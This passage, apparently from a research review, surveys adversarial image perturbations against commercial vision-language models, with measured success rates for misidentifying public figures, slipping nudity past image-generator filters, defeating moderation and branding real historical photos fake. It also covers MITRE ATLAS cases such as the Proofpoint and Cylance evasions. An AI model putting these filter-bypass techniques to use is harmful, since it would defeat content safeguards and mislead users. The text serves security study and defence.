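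| Attacker's aim | Altered images | Systems tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model name a chosen other person | 90 | 4 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Stop the model from naming the right person | 90 (the same images) | 4 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Get an image generator to accept a picture containing nudity | 100 | 3 | 70% to 100% |
| Get an image generator to edit a picture of a public figure | 100 | 1 | 86% |
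| Make the model call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8, five tries each | 6 | 37.5% to 100% |

The first two rows come from photographs of ten public figures, each altered towards the other nine. GPT and Claude refuse to identify people, so the test covered only four models. The gap between the rows is the usual one between targeted and untargeted attacks. The second row also counts any reply that fails to name the right person, including "I don't know". An attacker who wants a model to accuse an innocent celebrity needs a targeted success, but an untargeted one is enough to get a celebrity's picture past a filter. The 86% success rate against such a filter is consistent with this.

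All three image generators refused every original picture containing nudity. Two commercial detectors also flagged the originals, with average confidence above 98%, but classified the altered versions as neutral with about 91% confidence. Given the altered versions, the generators produced cartoons that still showed the explicit content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system approves requests based on the model's internal summary of the image, which the attack changes, but draws from the visible content, which the attack barely alters.

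The eight historical photographs included pictures of the Moon landing and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Grok called the photographs fake in 97.5% of tries, GPT-5.4 and Llama each in 67.5%, Qwen in 47.5% and Claude in 37.5%. Because the sample is so small, differences of ten or twenty points are weak evidence that the models differ.

Other results are single cases without a measured rate, but they indicate the possible harm. Five of the six models described an acne drug that causes severe birth defects as safe to take during pregnancy when given an altered photograph of it, in all five tries. Only Gemini recognised the drug and gave a warning. In a shopping test, all the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture. Web search may not correct such mistakes, since Google's reverse image search returned results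 about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

### Text, visible changes and hand-picked pictures

Written words in an image make it harder to attack, because these models read text well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot often worked, but the attack failed again when the user asked what the article said about the person. The attack on medicine packaging needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

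A long answer can also reveal the attack. When asked to compare two pairs of shoes, Grok recommended the worn-out pair and praised its "Air Jordan styling", although the pictured shoes had no brand. An attacker who controls the question can ask for a short answer, but one who only posts an image cannot control what the user asks.

Some of the changes are visible, especially in large images, but smaller changes work badly. At 4/255, the targeted identity attack almost never succeeded. When the researchers showed Claude, Grok and GPT an original image beside its altered version, the models described two different people. But when asked which image had been manipulated, all three chose correctly. The models could evidently detect the alteration, but did not use that information until asked.

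Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target pictures by hand, and some pairs work better than others. For instance, changing one man into another succeeded more often than changing a man into a woman. The researchers describe their success rates as strict lower bounds, because a real attacker can test many versions on a private account and publish only one that works. That argument is sound for an attacker who can choose freely among pictures, but weaker for one who must get a particular picture past a filter, since the average picture may be harder to alter than the hand-picked ones.

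### How success depends on the threshold

Most other tests on commercial vision-language models use the same task as Jia's filter experiments, in which the attacker tries to make the model describe a picture the attacker has chosen instead of the one it was shown. A language model scores how similar this description is to a description of the chosen picture, from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success if the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

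In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) report results for the same attack at four thresholds, using 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255.

| Threshold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
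| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

Across all the commercial models in the study, including versions with extended reasoning, success rates ranged from 72% to 94% at the loosest threshold and from 3% to 15% at the strictest. The altered images and the models' answers were the same at both thresholds, so a success rate reported without its threshold is not very informative.

A threshold at either end of the scale is a poor measure of success. The scoring instructions define scores between 0.3 and 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", so a threshold of 0.3 can count an attack as successful when the attacker wanted a red bus and the model describes a busy street. A threshold of 0.9 requires nearly the same meaning, which two accurate descriptions of one picture might not reach. Yuan and colleagues also counted how often the main nouns from the chosen picture appeared in the answer. For GPT-5.4,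 at least one appeared 73% of the time and all of them 20% of the time, so the attack often conveyed only part of the picture.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported attack success rates of up to 97% at a threshold of 0.3. The highest rate was against GPT-5, using a version of the attack that sent the target 121 queries per image. A version that never queried the target reached 93%. People who checked 300 of the automatic verdicts agreed with 93.7% of them, so the scoring seems to have been reliable at that threshold.

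Results can disagree even when the threshold is the same. An older attack called M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% of attempts in the October test but 77% in Yuan's. Both tests used photographs from the same two collections and the same perturbation budget, so something else in the set-up must have differed a great deal. M-Attack's success rate against GPT-5.4 has varied much less, at 23.0%, 23.4% and 29.1% in three studies with a threshold of 0.5. The October figures for the older attacks are therefore a doubtful basis for judging how much better the new one is.

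### Tests that need no similarity score

A tester can avoid the threshold by asking questions that have a right answer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, asked six commercial models questions about ordinary and altered photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the ordinary photographs to 16.1% on the altered ones. They also tested image moderation, where a model decides whether a picture contains violence, sexual content, illegal activity or something shocking.

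| Model | Unsafe pictures detected, original | Unsafe pictures detected, altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

The models often supported the wrong verdict with a harmless description, such as people walking near a wall. For a platform that relies on one model to screen uploads, these figures are more worrying than any similarity score, because the attacker only needs the model to miss what is in the image, not to describe a particular different one.

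On the description task, with the threshold at 0.5, the same attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, close to the 75.0% that Jia's team measured on six. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 16/255. Nie and colleagues also tried smaller budgets on six of the ten models, and the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The success rate of Yuan's attack fell faster, from 60% at 16/255 to 28.3% at 8/255 and 4% at 4/255.

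More reasoning did not protect the models. The attack by Nie and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 64% of attempts without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning. The rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, extended reasoning lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 only from 76.8% to 74.0%. They think the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning starts, which would leave the reasoning with nothing correct to work from.

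A light blur was much more effective. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, it cut the success rate of Yuan's attack from 43% to 3% against GPT-5.4, from 55% to 22% against Gemini and from 82% to 29% against Claude. The attacker had not prepared for the blur, and the earlier experiments on filters suggest that it would protect much less against an attacker who had.

### Are newer models harder to fool?

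Companies replace their models every few months, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma et al., May 2026) introduced PRAF-Attack and tested it on two generations of each major model family. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan et al., November 2026) ran the same attack with the same five surrogates on newer models. Both papers used a threshold of 0.5.

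| Family | Older model, May | Newer model, May | Newest model, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 92.5% (GPT-4o) | 60.8% (GPT-5.4) | 31.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini | 81.3% (Gemini 2.5) | 70.2% (Gemini 3.1) | 45.5% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Claude | 69.2% (Claude 4.6) | 76.5% (Claude 4.7) | 69.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

GPT and Gemini appear to have become much harder to fool, while Claude has hardly changed. The May and November columns are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different photographs and language models to score the answers. Both teams also attacked the open model InternVL3.5, though in different sizes, which allows a rough check. Those attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time in May and 79.2% in November. The November test may therefore have been about ten points harder, which would explain only part of the fall of 29 points for GPT and 25 for Gemini.

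The tests don't show the cause. The companies might have trained their models to resist such images, or the newer image encoders might resemble the public surrogates less. In the second case, an attacker with better surrogates could regain much of the lost success rate.

Attacks are also improving. Shahgir and colleagues trained a small network to produce a good starting point for each attack, which raised success to 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% on Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% on Claude Opus 5.5. On a second set of photographs, showing objects from unusual angles, success was 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%. Used alone, the small network fooled six open models 54.9% of the time on average, with about a hundredth of the computation of an ordinary attack. An attacker altering thousands of images may prefer using less computation to gaining a few extra points of success.

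### Demonstrations and crimes

Public records of attacks on AI systems, such as the MITRE ATLAS catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, mix researchers' demonstrations with real crimes. Researchers carried out two of the catalogue's best-known evasion cases, both from 2019.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter attached its scores to the messages it processed. They trained a copy of the filter on those scores and used it to learn which wording gave emails better scores. Laboratory studies had used the same kind of surrogate attack, but this one targeted a product that many companies used. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the weakness as CVE-2019-20634.

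In the second, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got malicious files past Cylance's antivirus software by adding harmless material from a video game. This worked on all ten leading malicious programs they tried and on nearly 90% of a larger set of 384. The change was large and easy to see in an opened file, but nobody was expected to inspect the files.

The confirmed crimes used simpler methods. According to ATLAS, two people in China defeated the face recognition that protected a government tax system and collected $77 million through false invoices in a scheme that began in 2018. They replaced the camera's view with a fake video. The system accepted the convincing fake face, so they didn't need to find a small change that would confuse the model. The 2018 phishing campaign that hid invisible characters in web addresses came closer to an adversarial example, but adding those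 characters requires no model or gradients.

Almost no real-world adversarial attacks on vision-language models had been recorded by the spring of 2026. Zhang and colleagues discussed what platforms should do if such attacks "start appearing in the wild", and said adversarial examples had so far had little impact on real security. In February they had reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, and offered to wait two months before publishing, but they received no reply.

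### Easier routes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) anticipated this pattern in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker would have to keep a change too small to notice, and found few. For example, an attacker could knock over a stop sign, which works on every car and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Researchers often worry instead about carefully designed stickers that could make a driverless car misread the sign.

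In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying. The criminals had used simple methods such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. These changes exploit a weakness of the model, so the pages are adversarial examples in a broad sense, but there was no sign that anyone had calculated the changes.

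Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how their organisations use AI and what outsiders can access. They concluded that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice, where they may not see the training data, the model or even its outputs. This objection applies most to white-box attacks and to query attacks that need thousands of outputs, and least to transfer attacks like Zhang's, which need only public encoders and the ability to post a picture.

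Zhang and colleagues accept that attackers often have simpler ways to get what they want, but argue that vision-language models have created a new case where an attack does harm because the change is invisible. If a user asks a chatbot whether a famous photograph is real, a crude alteration would put the user on guard, while a subtle one would give them no reason to suspect that the model is answering about something else.

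The reply is convincing for fact-checking, where the audience and the model look at the same picture and the attacker needs them to see different things, but less so for some other cases. A dishonest seller can already post a photograph of a better product. That would give a buyer who complains clear evidence of fraud, though, while an altered photograph of the real product is easier to deny. On a platform that screens images, the attacker needs the banned content to stay recognisable but doesn't need to hide the change, so cropping, covering or redrawing part of the picture may work just as well.

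### Attacks that nobody reports

A low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare. A successful adversarial example looks like one of the many ordinary mistakes that models make. A moderation team that finds a banned picture online will usually delete it without testing whether someone altered its pixels. A company that recognises an attack has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and publishing the details could help others repeat it.

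If victims recognised one attack in ten and made one in ten of those public, there would be a 37% chance that a hundred attacks left no public record. The true rates are unknown, so incident records can establish that attacks have happened but can't be used to estimate how often.

Researchers, by contrast, publish their successes quickly because they gain from doing so, which makes demonstrations look more common relative to crimes than they are. Simple tricks are also easier to recognise afterwards than calculated perturbations. An analyst who opens a phishing page can see a blurred logo at once, but may need a special test to find a calculated pixel change of 8/255. Some of attackers' apparent preference for simple tricks may therefore reflect this difference in detection, but probably not all of it, since simple tricks work, cost almost nothing and need no expertise.
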